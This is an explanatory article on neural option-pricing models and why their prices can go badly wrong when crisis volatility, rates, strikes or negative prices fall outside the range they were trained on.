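# Neural option-pricing models outside their training range: errors in high-volatility and crisis markets

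## Neural pricing models and the range they are trained on

A neural option-pricing model is a neural network that takes in numbers describing a financial contract and the state of the market, and returns a price for the contract. Banks and researchers build these models for speed. Many contracts have no price formula, so they are usually priced by simulating thousands of possible market paths. This can take seconds or minutes, while a trading desk wants an answer in milliseconds. The builders fit the network to examples of correct prices, which cover a limited range of inputs called the training range. A financial crisis can push volatility (the size of the swings in an asset's price) and other inputs far outside this range. The network then has to extrapolate, and its prices may be badly wrong.

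A learned pricing model is trained on examples to compute a price from market and contract inputs. There are two kinds. A neural surrogate learns to reproduce the output of a slower pricing method, called its reference pricer, which may be a formula, an equation solver or a simulation. A market-trained network learns directly from option prices observed in the market. A surrogate has two separate sources of error, since the network can deviate from its reference pricer and the reference pricer can deviate from the market.

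### Options and the Black–Scholes formula

A call option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a fixed price, the strike. A put option gives the right to sell at the strike. The right ends on a set date, the maturity, and a European option can be exercised only on that date. A call with a strike of 100 pays 20 if the share is at 120 at maturity, and nothing if the share is below 100. Moneyness is the ratio of the asset's price to the strike. A call is in the money when that ratio is above 1, at the money when it is close to 1, and out of the money when it is below 1.

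The Black–Scholes formula gives the price of a European call on an asset that pays no dividends:

C = S·N(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)·T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here C is the price of the call today, S the current price of the asset, K the strike, T the time to maturity in years, r the riskless interest rate and σ the volatility, meaning the standard deviation of the asset's returns over a year. N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A put with the same strike and maturity costs C − S + K·e^(−rT).

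Apart from discounting, volatility and time affect the price only through the product σ√T, the total volatility. With a share price and strike of 100 and an interest rate of zero, a one-year call costs 7.97 at a volatility of 20% and 31.08 at 80%. A three-month call at 80% costs 15.85, the same as a one-year call at 40%, because both have a total volatility of 0.4. Two slopes of the formula matter for hedging. Delta is the change in the option's price per unit change in the asset's price, and vega is the change per unit change in volatility.

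Traders can look up every input to the Black–Scholes formula except the volatility, σ. Because a call's price rises with volatility, only one volatility makes the formula match the option's market price. This is the implied volatility, which software finds numerically because no closed formula exists for it. The implied volatilities for all strikes and maturities on one asset form its volatility surface, which would be flat if volatility were constant, as Black–Scholes assumes. On share indices the surface normally slopes, with higher implied volatilities at low strikes, where buyers of puts pay for protection against a crash.

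### Static arbitrage

Some sets of option prices are wrong under any model, because a trader could lock in a riskless profit from them at once. This is static arbitrage. *Implied volatility models without static arbitrage* (2026) gives the classical result that a set of European call prices is free of it exactly when three conditions hold:

- Call spread: the call price never rises as the strike rises (∂C/∂K ≤ 0).
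- Butterfly: the call price is a convex function of the strike (∂²C/∂K² ≥ 0).
- Calendar spread: the call price never falls as the maturity lengthens (∂C/∂T ≥ 0), once interest and dividends are out of the comparison.

*DYSANOS Generative Dynamic Smooth Arbitrage-free Non-parametric Option Surfaces* (2026) adds boundary conditions requiring that a call be worth its payoff at maturity and that its price approach zero as the strike grows without limit.

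The butterfly condition is the least obvious of these. Suppose a model prices calls with strikes of 90, 100 and 110 at 14, 10 and 5. The prices fall as the strike rises, as they should. But a trader can buy one 90 call, sell two 100 calls and buy one 110 call, and receive 20 − 14 − 5 = 1 for a position that can never lose money and pays up to 10 at maturity. *Arbitrage-free SVI volatility surfaces* (2012) states that the absence of butterfly arbitrage guarantees a non-negative probability density for the future price, so the model in the example has in effect assigned a negative probability to some outcomes.

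An ordinary neural network does not have these conditions built in. How closely it satisfies them depends on how closely it fits training prices that satisfy them, and it has no such prices outside the training range.

### Why banks want faster pricing

Monte Carlo simulation prices a contract by drawing random paths for the asset, calculating the payoff on each, and averaging and discounting the results. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of paths, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many paths. There is often little alternative for contracts whose payoff depends on the whole path. *Hyper-Network-Based Neural Approximators for Lifecycle Derivative Pricing on Low-Dimensional Manifolds*, by Rosen, McClelland and Issakov of the software company Numerix, uses one such contract, the autocallable, as its example. Their version makes a fixed payout if the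 share is above its starting price at a quarterly check, and turns into a sold put if the share ever touches 92% of that starting price. They used ten simulations of 10,000 paths for each set of inputs.

Computing one such price is manageable, but a bank needs many. A dealer quoting to clients must reprice whenever the market moves. Calibration, the search for model parameters that reproduce market prices, reprices the same options at every step. Risk runs reprice whole portfolios under many scenarios, for instance to estimate losses on a bad day or to adjust values for the chance that a counterparty defaults (one of the valuation adjustments known as XVA). *Essays on deep learning in option pricing* (Heidarzadeh, 2026) describes Monte Carlo and equation solvers as scaling poorly for such work when a contract depends on many variables.

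Calibration was an early use of neural pricing models. Horvath, Muguruza and Tomas (2019), in *Deep Learning Volatility*, worked with rough volatility models, which describe markets well but are slow to simulate. They ran the simulations in advance, trained a network on the results, and then used it to calibrate the models in a few milliseconds. Slow preparation also allows fast pricing of other contracts. Sester and Xu (2025), in *Fast catastrophe bond valuation with neural-network surrogates*, priced bonds whose payout depends on insured losses. Their networks priced a thousand bonds in 0.03 to 0.04 seconds, compared with 40 seconds to almost ten minutes by simulation, although producing the training examples had first taken 24 to 33 hours.

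Evidence of what banks use is older and patchier than the research. *How XVA quants learned to stop worrying and trust the machine*, a Risk.net article from the early 2020s, reported that Scotiabank was using a network from the start-up Riskfuel to approximate its Monte Carlo models. It also reported that traders and risk managers at Danske Bank were using another network, though not for official figures sent to regulators. According to *Derivatives house of the year*, an award profile from 2022, JP Morgan priced as much as 70% of its Euro Stoxx index options book with a machine-learning program, but the profile gives no detail of the program's design. According to *Quant house of the year*, Crédit Agricole CIB put a network into production for callable products in the second quarter of 2022, but the network only estimates the value of not exercising yet within a Monte Carlo simulation.

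There is little public evidence from 2025 and 2026 on banks' use of neural pricing models. The trading-software vendor Murex added neural networks to its pricing system over the year before its 2026 industry award. In Murex's *Pricing and analytics*, the company's head of trading and financial engineering says the results have Monte Carlo accuracy at close to the speed of pricing simple options. The profile doesn't name any bank that uses the networks, or give training ranges or error figures. Rosen and colleagues report detailed tests, all on simulated markets. The evidence that banks price with surrogates today therefore comes mainly from vendors' accounts and reports that are several years old, and neither shows how a production network behaved in a crisis.

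### How a surrogate is made

The procedure has changed little since Liu, Oosterlee and Bohte described it in *Pricing options and computing implied volatilities using neural networks* (2018). In their simplest case, a neural network approximates the Black–Scholes formula, which is already fast to compute but gives exact answers to check the network against.

They began by choosing a range for each input:

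| Input | Training range |
|---|---|
| Asset price divided by strike | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Time to maturity | 0.2 to 1.1 years |
| Riskless interest rate | 2% to 10% |
| Volatility | 1% to 100% |

They drew a million random points from these ranges and used the formula to compute the call price at each point as a fraction of the strike. They randomly assigned 90% of the examples to training and 10% to testing. The network had four hidden layers of 400 units each. Training adjusted its weights step by step to reduce the mean squared difference between its prices and the formula's. On the test points, which came from the same ranges as the training points, the error was about 0.009% of the strike. In an application, the trained network then replaces the original pricer.

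A slower reference pricer changes only the second step, because each example then requires a simulation. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) still teaches the method with a Black–Scholes surrogate. It explains that the method is useful because volatility, interest rate and strike are all inputs, so one training run covers every combination of them.

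The volatility range in the table is wide, but the maturity range starts at 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, so it excludes one-month options in any market. The interest-rate range excludes every option when rates are below 2%. A second network in the same paper approximated the Heston model, in which volatility varies randomly. Its range for the starting variance was 0.05 to 0.5, which corresponds to volatilities of about 22% to 71%, so it excludes quiet markets at 15% volatility as well as violent ones at 90%.

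The trained network does not enforce these limits. Given a volatility of 150%, it performs the same calculations as for any other input and returns a number that looks like an ordinary price.

### What a test score measures

Let F(x) be the network's price at inputs x and R(x) the reference pricer's price. The usual test score is the average of (F(x) − R(x))² over test points drawn from the training range, so it depends only on how F behaves there. A second network, G, could agree with F everywhere inside the range but return double the correct price when volatility exceeds 100%, which is outside the range. F and G would have the same test score, and further testing inside the range could not distinguish them, however good the score.

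The universal approximation theorems for neural networks also apply only within a bounded region, where a large enough network can come as close as desired to a continuous function. Ruf and Wang (2020), in *Neural networks for option pricing and hedging*, compare them to the theorem that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region. A polynomial can follow a curve closely across an interval and move steeply away from it just past the end, where the theorem does not limit the error.

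The phrase "out-of-sample", common in this literature, means that the test points are new, though they may still come from the region covered in training. Van den Berg (2026), in *Fast, Reliable, and Error-Bounded Option Pricing with Pretrained Neural Networks*, calls his test set strictly out-of-sample because none of its parameter combinations occurs in the training set, but both sets fill the same region. Rosen and colleagues tested on 200 simulated market histories produced by the same technique as the training data, with a different random seed. They acknowledge that extreme conditions poorly covered in training could reduce accuracy. Their training range is also hard to specify as a table of limits, because they started from historical market data and added random noise. Its edge therefore depends on which combinations of prices, rates and volatilities that process produced.

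Sester and Xu state the restriction most plainly. They describe their network as an interpolator on its stated ranges, and for contracts outside those ranges they advise simulating more examples and retraining, or using the simulation directly. They ran one check beyond the ranges, on a dense grid of inputs, and found that the price always moved in the right direction as each input changed. This gives some reassurance about the shape of the price function but is weak evidence that the price level is right, since a price can fall when it should and still be far too high.

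### Networks trained on market prices

The first neural pricing models were trained on market prices. Ruf and Wang trace them to the early 1990s and count more than a hundred papers since. A typical network takes moneyness, time to maturity and an estimate of volatility as inputs and is trained to predict the observed option price. This requires no theory of how prices move, but, as van den Berg notes, the network inherits the noise in the quotes and any arbitrage violations among them.

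The builder of a surrogate can extend its training range to a volatility of 200% by sampling inputs there and running the reference pricer on them. A market-trained network can learn only from past market prices, few of which come from crises. It is also harder to check, because its prices can be compared only with market quotes, which exist only for conditions that have occurred. A surrogate's prices can be compared with the reference pricer's at any input.

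A neural pricing model's test scores can be misleading even within its training range. Ruf and Wang found that some studies split their data at random, so the training and test sets contain observations from the same period. This leaks information between the sets and makes the reported error too low. They recommend training on earlier prices and testing on later ones. If both periods were calm, however, the test still gives little evidence of how the model would perform in a crisis.

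### Three sources of error in a crisis

Let M(x) be the market price for inputs x. The gap between a surrogate's price and the market's then splits exactly into two parts:

F(x) − M(x) = [F(x) − R(x)] + [R(x) − M(x)]

The difference F(x) − R(x) is the network's own error. It can grow in a crisis because of an input shift, in which the model receives different inputs and has to extrapolate, while the correct price for each input stays the same. A bank can measure this error without market data by running the reference pricer on the crisis inputs.

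The difference R(x) − M(x) would exist even if the bank had no network. It can grow when the reference pricer's assumptions are too simple for new market conditions. For example, a Black–Scholes pricer with a single volatility cannot reproduce a steep volatility surface, and a surrogate that matches the pricer perfectly will have the same errors.

Pricing error can also grow through a relationship shift, in which the market attaches a different price to the same inputs. This happened to US share options after the crash of October 1987. Implied volatilities had hardly varied with the strike before the crash, but they began to do so as investors came to pay more for protection against large falls. For a model whose inputs were the share price, strike, maturity, interest rate and past volatility, the same inputs now corresponded to a different correct price. A model that takes the current volatility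 surface as an input accounts for part of such a change, because the surface changes too.

A network trained on market prices has no reference pricer, so it is exposed both to extrapolation errors and to changes in the relationship between its inputs and option prices. These two problems are hard to tell apart when a crisis causes both at once.

Comparing a surrogate's prices only with market prices can hide how poorly it copies the reference pricer. Suppose an option trades at 40, the reference pricer gives 34 and the network gives 39. The network is 5 away from the pricer it is supposed to copy, but only 1 away from the market price, because its error offsets most of the pricer's own error of 6. On another contract, errors of the same sizes could add up to 11.

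These problems have different remedies. Training on a wider range reduces extrapolation but does not correct a reference pricer that no longer fits the market. Correcting that error requires recalibrating or replacing the reference pricer, then retraining the surrogate on its new output. When the relationship between inputs and option prices changes, a network trained on market data needs prices from the changed market, but few are available in the first days of a crisis.

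## Comparing crisis inputs with the training data

A surrogate has to extrapolate in a crisis if market values move outside the ranges its builders chose for its training data. A bank can check those ranges in advance against values from past crises, without running the network.

### How high volatility has gone

The usual measure of volatility in US shares is the Cboe Volatility Index (VIX). It gives the volatility that S&P 500 option prices imply for the next 30 days, as an annual percentage. End-of-day risk reports use closing values, but a desk that reprices options throughout the day also has to handle intraday highs, which can be well above the close.

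| Episode | VIX at the close | Intraday high |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2008 | 80.86 (20 November) | 89.53 (24 October) |
| March 2020 | 82.69 (16 March) | 85.47 |
| August 2024 | about 38.6 (5 August) | above 65 (5 August) |

The 2008 values and the 2020 close come from Bloomberg's *Stock Market Volatility Tops Financial Crisis With VIX at Record*, and the other figures from NBC New York. In April 2025 the VIX closed at 45.31, its highest close since the early months of the pandemic (Yahoo! Finance, *VIX Closes at Highest Since 2020 as Stock Slide Accelerates*), and it rose further in the following days. SIFMA, the US securities industry association, gives similar peaks of 45.74 for 1998 and 45.08 for 2002 in *The VIX's Wild Ride* (2020).

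The VIX did not exist in 1987, but Cboe later calculated an older version of it, the VXO, for that period. According to Macroption's *VIX All-Time Highs and Biggest Spikes*, the VXO rose from 36.37 to 150.19 on 19 October 1987. The VXO is calculated differently from today's VIX, so the two series are only roughly comparable.

Volatility can also move outside the training range quickly. In August 2024 the VIX rose from about 17 to about 23 within a week, passed 65 the next Monday morning, and was back below 40 that afternoon. A bank that compared its inputs with the training range once a week could have missed the whole episode.

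The VIX also understates the most extreme inputs. It combines options at many strikes, and index puts at low strikes have higher implied volatilities than the VIX. Individual shares are usually more volatile than the index.

### Other inputs that move in a crisis

Option prices do not rise evenly when volatility rises. Gradojevic and Kukolj (2022) report in *Unlocking the black box* that during the Covid crash, between 19 February and 23 March 2020, the average out-of-the-money put on the S&P 500 rose from $25.40 to $105.83, while the average out-of-the-money call fell from $39.64 to $34.99. Relative to the index, which fell by about 34% over those weeks, the average put became more than six times as expensive and the average call about a third more expensive.

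Part of this difference comes from the mix of contracts. After the index fell, many strikes were far above it, and the nearly worthless calls at those strikes lowered the call average. The rest probably reflects a steeper skew, meaning a larger gap between the implied volatilities at low and high strikes. Gradojevic and Kukolj interpret the prices as a sign of extreme pessimism among option traders.

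The term structure, which is the pattern of implied volatility across maturities, changes as well. Long-dated options usually have higher implied volatilities than short-dated ones in a calm market. In a crisis the order reverses, because traders expect the turmoil to fade. The Heston model shows how. Its variance (volatility squared) starts at v₀ and drifts towards a long-run level v̄ at a speed κ. The average variance it predicts between now and maturity T is

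v̄ + (v₀ − v̄)·(1 − e^(−κT)) / (κT)

*A neural network-based framework for financial model calibration* (2019) gives this formula for fitting the model to VIX quotes. With κ = 3 and a long-run volatility of 20%, a starting volatility of 15% gives 15.7% over one month and 18.6% over one year. A starting volatility of 80% gives 75.6% and 48.0%. The one-month figure rises by 60 percentage points and the one-year figure by only 29, so the curve slopes downwards instead of upwards.

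Interest rates often fall when volatility rises in a crisis. The US Federal Reserve cut its policy rate almost to zero on 15 March 2020, the day before the VIX's record close. The training data for the Black–Scholes surrogate built by Liu and colleagues includes volatility as high as that close, but not interest rates that low.

Companies cut dividends in a downturn, which raises the forward price of their shares (the price agreed today for later delivery). Some surrogates have no input for dividends. *Deep calibration with random grids* (Baschetti, Bormetti and Rossi, 2024) and *Uncertainty and Explainability in Deep Rough Volatility* (Brigo, Huser and Leonte, 2026) set both interest rates and dividends to zero. Users of such networks have to account for rates and dividends separately, for example by working with forward prices.

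The value of a contract on several shares also depends on the correlations between them, and shares tend to fall together in a crisis. Gradojevic and Kukolj cite research that found a much stronger link between the returns of Chinese and G7 companies during the pandemic. If two shares each have a volatility of 60%, an equally weighted basket of them has a volatility of 48% when their correlation is 0.3 and 58% when it is 0.9. A network trained on correlations up to 0.7 would have to extrapolate at 0.9 even if both volatilities were within its training range.

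### Published training ranges

A surrogate for the Heston model takes the model's parameters as inputs, so the VIX has to be translated into those parameters before a comparison. The formula above expresses 30-day variance as a weighted average of v₀ and v̄, so the variance can't exceed the larger of the two. Liu and colleagues trained their Heston surrogate on values of v₀ and v̄ up to 0.5. No combination of parameters in that range can produce a 30-day volatility above √0.5, or about 71%.

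The same reasoning works for rough volatility models. In the rough Bergomi model used by Horvath and colleagues, the inputs include the forward variances, which are the variances expected over successive future periods. In *Shapley-based Structural Analysis of Neural Calibration for Stochastic Volatility Models*, Afzali, Della Corte and Papapantoleon (2026) trained networks for the reverse task of calculating the model's parameters from a volatility surface. For these networks, the ceiling applies to the surfaces in their training data.

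| Network | Model | Variance range in training | Highest 30-day volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Heston | initial 0.05–0.5, long-run 0–0.5 | 71% |
| Brigo and colleagues | rough Heston | initial and long-run 0.01–0.25 | 50% |
| Baschetti and colleagues | rough Heston, rough Bergomi | short end 0.005–0.13, long end 0.025–0.16, plus a hump | about 50% |
| Horvath and colleagues | rough Bergomi | forward 0.01–0.16 | 40% |
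| Afzali and colleagues | rough Heston | initial 0.026–0.078, long-run 0.072–0.150 | under 39% |
| Afzali and colleagues | Heston | initial 0.0001–0.04, long-run 0.01–0.20 | about 30% |

The last column follows from the ranges. Its value in the final row uses κ = 10, the fastest mean reversion in the training data, which raises variance from its low starting level most quickly.

The record closes of 2008 and 2020 are above every ceiling in the table. The intraday high of August 2024 is above all of them except that of Liu and colleagues. The April 2025 close of 45.31 is above the ceilings for the network of Horvath and colleagues and both sets of networks from Afzali and colleagues. However, Horvath and colleagues used a higher ceiling of 0.25, or 50%, for their calibration to ten years of S&P 500 data, which covers 45.31 but not the record closes of 2008 or 2020.

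Two of these papers appeared in September and October 2026, more than six years after the record close. They are about how calibration works and how uncertain its results are, and they don't present their ranges as safe for a crisis. *Joint deep calibration of the 4-factor PDV model* (2025), which uses a model where volatility depends on past price moves, states that its main concern is accuracy on typical volatility curves. The table covers only published research. Banks rarely disclose the ranges of the networks they use, which may be wider.

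Strikes can also fall outside the training range. Baschetti and colleagues trained their network on strikes between 1 − 0.55√T and 1 + 0.30√T times the asset's price, which is 0.84 to 1.09 times the price for one-month options. They state that the network cannot price options outside this range, but add that such options are typically illiquid.

The training range's lower limit on strike prices is reasonable in a calm market. At a volatility of 20%, the limit is 2.75 standard deviations below the current price, and few people trade options beyond it. At 80%, it is only 0.7 standard deviations below, so the range excludes many of the puts that investors buy as crash protection.

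Contracts already on the bank's books can also move out of range. When the S&P 500 fell 12% on 16 March 2020, a one-month option struck at the previous close then had a strike of 1.14 times the index, above the limit of 1.09. Brigo and colleagues reduce this problem in their volatility surfaces by measuring strikes in standard deviations, so the range of strikes widens as volatility rises. However, the volatility parameters still stop at 50%.

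Calibration affects whether a network extrapolates. Baschetti and colleagues search for parameters only within the training region. If a crisis calls for a higher variance, the search stops at the region's edge. The network then stays close to its reference pricer, but the pricer no longer matches the market, so the error appears in R(x) − M(x) instead of F(x) − R(x). Without such limits, the network may have to extrapolate. *Joint deep calibration of the 4-factor PDV model* warns that the optimiser may try parameter values that were absent from training, which can happen in a calm market as well.

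### Unusual combinations of inputs

Checking each input against its own range is not enough, because a combination of inputs can be absent from the training data even when each value is within range. Suppose a network takes one-month and one-year implied volatility as inputs. In its training data, both have a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and their correlation is 0.9. Each volatility is sometimes near 10% or 30%, but a one-month volatility of 30% almost never occurs with a one-year volatility of 10%.

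The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual such a combination is. It is defined as

D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where x is the list of inputs, μ the list of their means in the training data, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how widely each input varies and how the inputs move together. For two inputs with correlation ρ, let z₁ and z₂ be their distances from the mean in standard deviations. The formula then becomes

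D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

If both volatilities rise to 30%, then z₁ = z₂ = 2 and D² = (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 4.2, so the distance is about 2.1. If the one-month volatility rises to 30% and the one-year volatility falls to 10%, then z₂ = −2 and D² = (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80, so the distance is about 8.9. In both cases, each input is two standard deviations from its mean. If the training data follow a normal distribution, about 12% of examples are farther out than the first point, and practically none are farther out than the second.

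Afzali and colleagues "whiten" their volatility surfaces before training, converting the volatilities into uncorrelated numbers with equal spread. Ordinary distance between whitened surfaces is the same as Mahalanobis distance between the originals. A surface with an unusual shape therefore enters the network as a set of extreme numbers, even if each volatility on it is common.

The measure describes the training data with one mean and one covariance matrix, so it works poorly if the data form several separate clusters or a curved shape. It also shows only how unusual the inputs are, while the size of the pricing error depends on the prices the network produces for those inputs.

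Mahalanobis distance is most useful for networks trained on market data or on whole volatility surfaces, whose inputs are strongly correlated. It adds little when the builder has drawn each parameter independently, as Horvath and colleagues did, because the training inputs are then uncorrelated. But independent draws rarely produce the inputs of a long crisis, when all eight forward variances in their rough Bergomi network are high at once. The chance that all eight fall in the top fifth of the range, where volatility is above 36%, is 0.2⁸, or about one in 390,000, so a training set of 68,000 examples like theirs would contain an average of 0.17 such markets.

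A market with a volatility of 38% at every maturity is thus inside the stated range, but the training data probably included none like it. The same calculation applies to a calm market with all eight variances in the bottom fifth. The network may still price both accurately, since networks can interpolate well across gaps. But the 12,000 test examples came from the same distribution and would rarely include such markets either, so a builder who wants to measure the error there would need to add them to the test set.

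### Negative oil prices

On 20 April 2020, the May futures contract for West Texas Intermediate (WTI), the main US grade of crude oil, settled at −$37.63 a barrel. Traders were paying others to take oil they had nowhere to store. The pricing formula is not defined for negative futures prices.

The exchanges priced many oil options with Black-76, a version of the Black–Scholes formula for futures. It uses the logarithm of the futures price divided by the strike, ln(F/K), and assumes that the price cannot fall below zero. If the futures price is negative and the strike is positive, the logarithm is undefined, so neither the formula nor any network that takes the log price as an input can compute an option price.

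The Bachelier model, which dates from 1900, avoids the logarithm. It assumes that changes in the price, measured in dollars, follow a normal distribution. Gross, Kruger and Toerien (2025), in *A comparative analysis of option pricing models*, set it beside Black–Scholes. With an interest rate of zero, its call price is

C = (F − K)·N(d) + σ√T·n(d), where d = (F − K) / (σ√T)

Here n is the density of the standard normal distribution, and σ is measured in dollars instead of percent. If the futures price is −$5, the strike is zero, σ is $40 a year and the option has one month left, the call is worth about $2.53. It has value because the price may climb back above zero.

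The exchanges had prepared for this. On 8 April CME Clearing (2020), the clearing house for the main WTI contract, announced that it might switch models if WTI futures settled between $8 and $11 a barrel. It switched a set of products to the Bachelier model on 22 April and also allowed for options with negative strikes (CME Clearing, *Switch to Bachelier Options Pricing Model*, 2020). ICE, which runs the Brent oil market, said it was ready to do the same (BOE Report, 2020), and its European clearing house followed. CME returned to its earlier models on 31 August (CME Clearing, *Transition Back to Whaley and Black 76 Options Pricing Methodology*, 2020).

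A surrogate for Black-76 could not have made that switch. It would still have approximated a pricing model that the exchange had stopped using, and it took volatility in percent. A bank would have needed a second network trained on Bachelier prices, or the Bachelier formula itself, which is fast enough for simple options.

A network that takes log prices will usually produce an error message when a price is negative, which is the safest outcome. Other designs can return wrong prices without warning. If the software replaces a negative price with a small positive one before taking the logarithm, the network returns a plausible option price based on the wrong input. A network that takes the plain ratio F/K can also fail this way. With a futures price of −$10 and a strike of −$20, the ratio is 0.5, so the network treats the call as far out of the money and nearly worthless, although it is $10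 in the money. The ratio is inside a typical training range, so a check on that input alone would not catch the mistake.

### Stress tests and risk scenarios

Banks send crisis inputs to their pricing models even when markets are calm. In a stress test, a bank revalues today's portfolio under deliberately extreme market moves, taken from a past crisis or a hypothetical one.

A bank can apply a past volatility move by adding the same number of points or by multiplying by the same factor, and the choice can determine whether the network extrapolates. The VXO rose by 113.82 points on 19 October 1987, to 4.13 times its previous level. If volatility today is 17%, adding the points gives 131%, while multiplying by the factor gives 70%. The Black–Scholes surrogate of Liu and colleagues has a limit of 100%, so it covers 70% but not 131%. Both volatilities are beyond every rough-volatility range in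 the table above.

Long simulations also produce extreme inputs. To estimate what it could lose if a counterparty defaults, a bank simulates the market years ahead and reprices its contracts along each path. With 10,000 paths and monthly steps over ten years, it prices each contract up to 1.2 million times. If one set of inputs in a thousand is outside the training range, the network extrapolates for up to 1,200 of those prices. An estimate of losses on the worst 1% of paths may depend heavily on these extrapolated prices.

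Errors in scenario prices are easy to overlook because nobody trades at those prices and there are no market quotes to check them against. They are easier to prevent than errors in a live crisis because the bank knows the scenario inputs before it needs the results. It can compare the inputs with the training range and run the slower reference pricer on those that fall outside.

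## How a network continues a price function beyond its data

Two networks can fit the same training examples equally well and still give different prices outside the training range. A network's prices there depend on its design and partly on its random starting weights.

### Why training leaves the outside undetermined

If no training example has a volatility above 30%, the network's prices above 30% have no effect on the training error.

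Each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result z through a fixed curve, the activation function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a network with one hidden layer contains a unit that computes max(0, σ − 0.3), where σ is volatility, and the network multiplies this by a weight w before adding it to the price. If no training example has a volatility above 30%, the unit returns zero for all of them. Changing w then has no effect on the training error, so training leaves w at its random starting value. At a volatility of 80%, the unit adds 0.5w to the price. Two networks that differ only in w, with values of 0 and 4, would give identical prices throughout the training range but differ by $2 at 80%.

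In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the problem with a sine curve. They trained two networks of the same design on the curve between −π and π, using x as the input for one and sin x and cos x as the inputs for the other. Both had an error of 0.3% inside the training interval. Between π and 3π, the first network's error was 155.9%, while the second's was still 0.3%. The choice of inputs gave the second network information that the data did not contain. Giving a pricing network total volatility as an input serves the same purpose.

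Noise in the training prices makes the ambiguity worse. Aguilar and colleagues consider two functions with a root-mean-square difference of ε inside the training range, and n training examples with normally distributed noise of standard deviation s. They prove that no test on those examples can guarantee a probability above N(√n·ε / 2s) of picking the correct function, where N is the normal distribution function used earlier. For 10,000 simulated prices, each with a sampling error of 10 cents, and two candidate price functions that differ by a tenth of a cent, the limit is N(0.5), or 69%, however far apart the two functions are at a volatility of 80%. Choosing the network with the best validation score does not avoid this limit, because validation prices from the same range are more examples of the same kind.

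### What the universal approximation theorems cover

The universal approximation theorems usually cover only a bounded region, so applying them to volatilities from 10% to 30% places no limit on the error at 80%. A bank could choose a larger region, from 10% to 150%, and the theorems would then guarantee that an accurate network for crisis volatilities exists. But they would not guarantee that training on examples between 10% and 30% finds it. In the example above, the networks with w = 0 and w = 4 can both be accurate on the smaller region, and at most one of them is right at 80%. Making a network deeper or wider can improve its fit inside the smaller region, but adds no information about prices outside it.

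Some theorems do cover unbounded regions. *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (2023) proves that networks can approximate a continuous function to the same tolerance everywhere, provided that the function approaches zero far from the origin. A call price instead approaches the share price as volatility rises. Some designs subtract a known limit of this kind, so the network only has to fit a remainder that approaches zero, as Antonov, Konikov and Piterbarg (2020) do in *Neural Networks with Asymptotics Control*. Neufeld and Schmocker (2024), in *Universal approximation results for neural networks with non-polynomial activation function*, cover a wider set of functions and their derivatives, but they use a weighted measure of error, which can give distant inputs very little weight. These theorems also prove only that accurate networks exist, not that training will produce one for a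 bank to use.

### How the activation function shapes the continuation

In an example from outside finance, *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (Kumar, 2025) compares three networks trained on 20 measurements of how far a building had settled into the ground over two years. The networks differed only in their activation function, and all three fitted the data to within about 2 to 3 mm. The correct settlement for year ten was 99.3 mm. The ReLU network predicted about 290 mm, while the tanh and sigmoid networks, whose activation functions level off at both ends, predicted about 60 mm.

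Along any straight line away from its training data, a ReLU network's output eventually becomes linear. Each unit is either off or linear in its inputs, so the output bends only at kinks, the points where a unit switches on or off. The line crosses a finite number of kinks, and the output is linear beyond the last one.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the predictions of ReLU networks become almost linear just outside the training data. They trained ordinary networks with up to four layers on simple curved functions, using more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each network, they picked 5,000 random directions, recorded 100 predictions along each one from the edge of the training data outwards, and fitted a straight line. In more than 96% of cases, the line explained over 99% of the variation in the predictions. They also proved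 that the output becomes linear along lines from the origin, but only for an idealised two-layer network with infinite width and infinitely small training steps.

Xu and colleagues also found that for a ReLU network to extrapolate well, the correct function must be linear and the training data must extend in every direction. Errors were much larger when one input had been constant in training. A pricing network that takes the interest rate as an input but has seen only one rate has this problem, even if prices respond almost linearly to the rate.

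Hanin (2021), in *Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D*, gives an exact result for networks with one input and one hidden layer. Of those that fit the data perfectly, the ones with the smallest weights continue along the line through the last two data points. If those two points are close together, this line is nearly the tangent to the price curve at the edge of the data.

Tanh and sigmoid networks flatten out instead. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that the output of such a network with a single input converges exponentially to a constant on each side of the training interval. The speed of convergence depends on the trained weights, so the output can keep rising for some distance before it levels off. Kumar's networks levelled off near the last value in their data, about 63 mm. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026),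 in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a sigmoid network on x² between −3 and 3, where the function reaches 9 at the edges. The network's output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

The same paper tests GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in recent networks. A single GELU unit flattens on one side and rises on the other, but a trained network usually contains units facing both ways. Of the 15 networks that Rocha and colleagues trained, 14 continued to grow on both sides. At x = 200, one of them returned about 1,100, while the correct value was 40,000.

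*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a different pattern in large image and text networks. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions drifted towards the constant that would have minimised training loss. For a network trained on squared error, this constant is the average training output. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the fixed terms added at each layer largely determined the output. A pricing network that behaved this way could lower its prices as volatility rose. If it had learned only at-the-money, three-month options on a $100 share, with volatilities spread evenly between 10% and 30%, its price would drift from $5.98 at 30% volatility back towards the training average of about $4 as volatility rose further.

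Rocha and colleagues explain how both findings can be right. Classifiers have bounded outputs, and many large networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. If a network has a few inputs, an unbounded output and no normalisation, nothing stops its output from growing. The Black–Scholes surrogate built by Liu and colleagues has four inputs and outputs a price, so it is closer to the networks that Xu and colleagues studied. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that a single normalisation layer keeps the output of an infinitely wide network bounded. A bounded price can still be far too low, and Rocha and colleagues warn that people are less likely to question a plausible constant than a price that is obviously too high.

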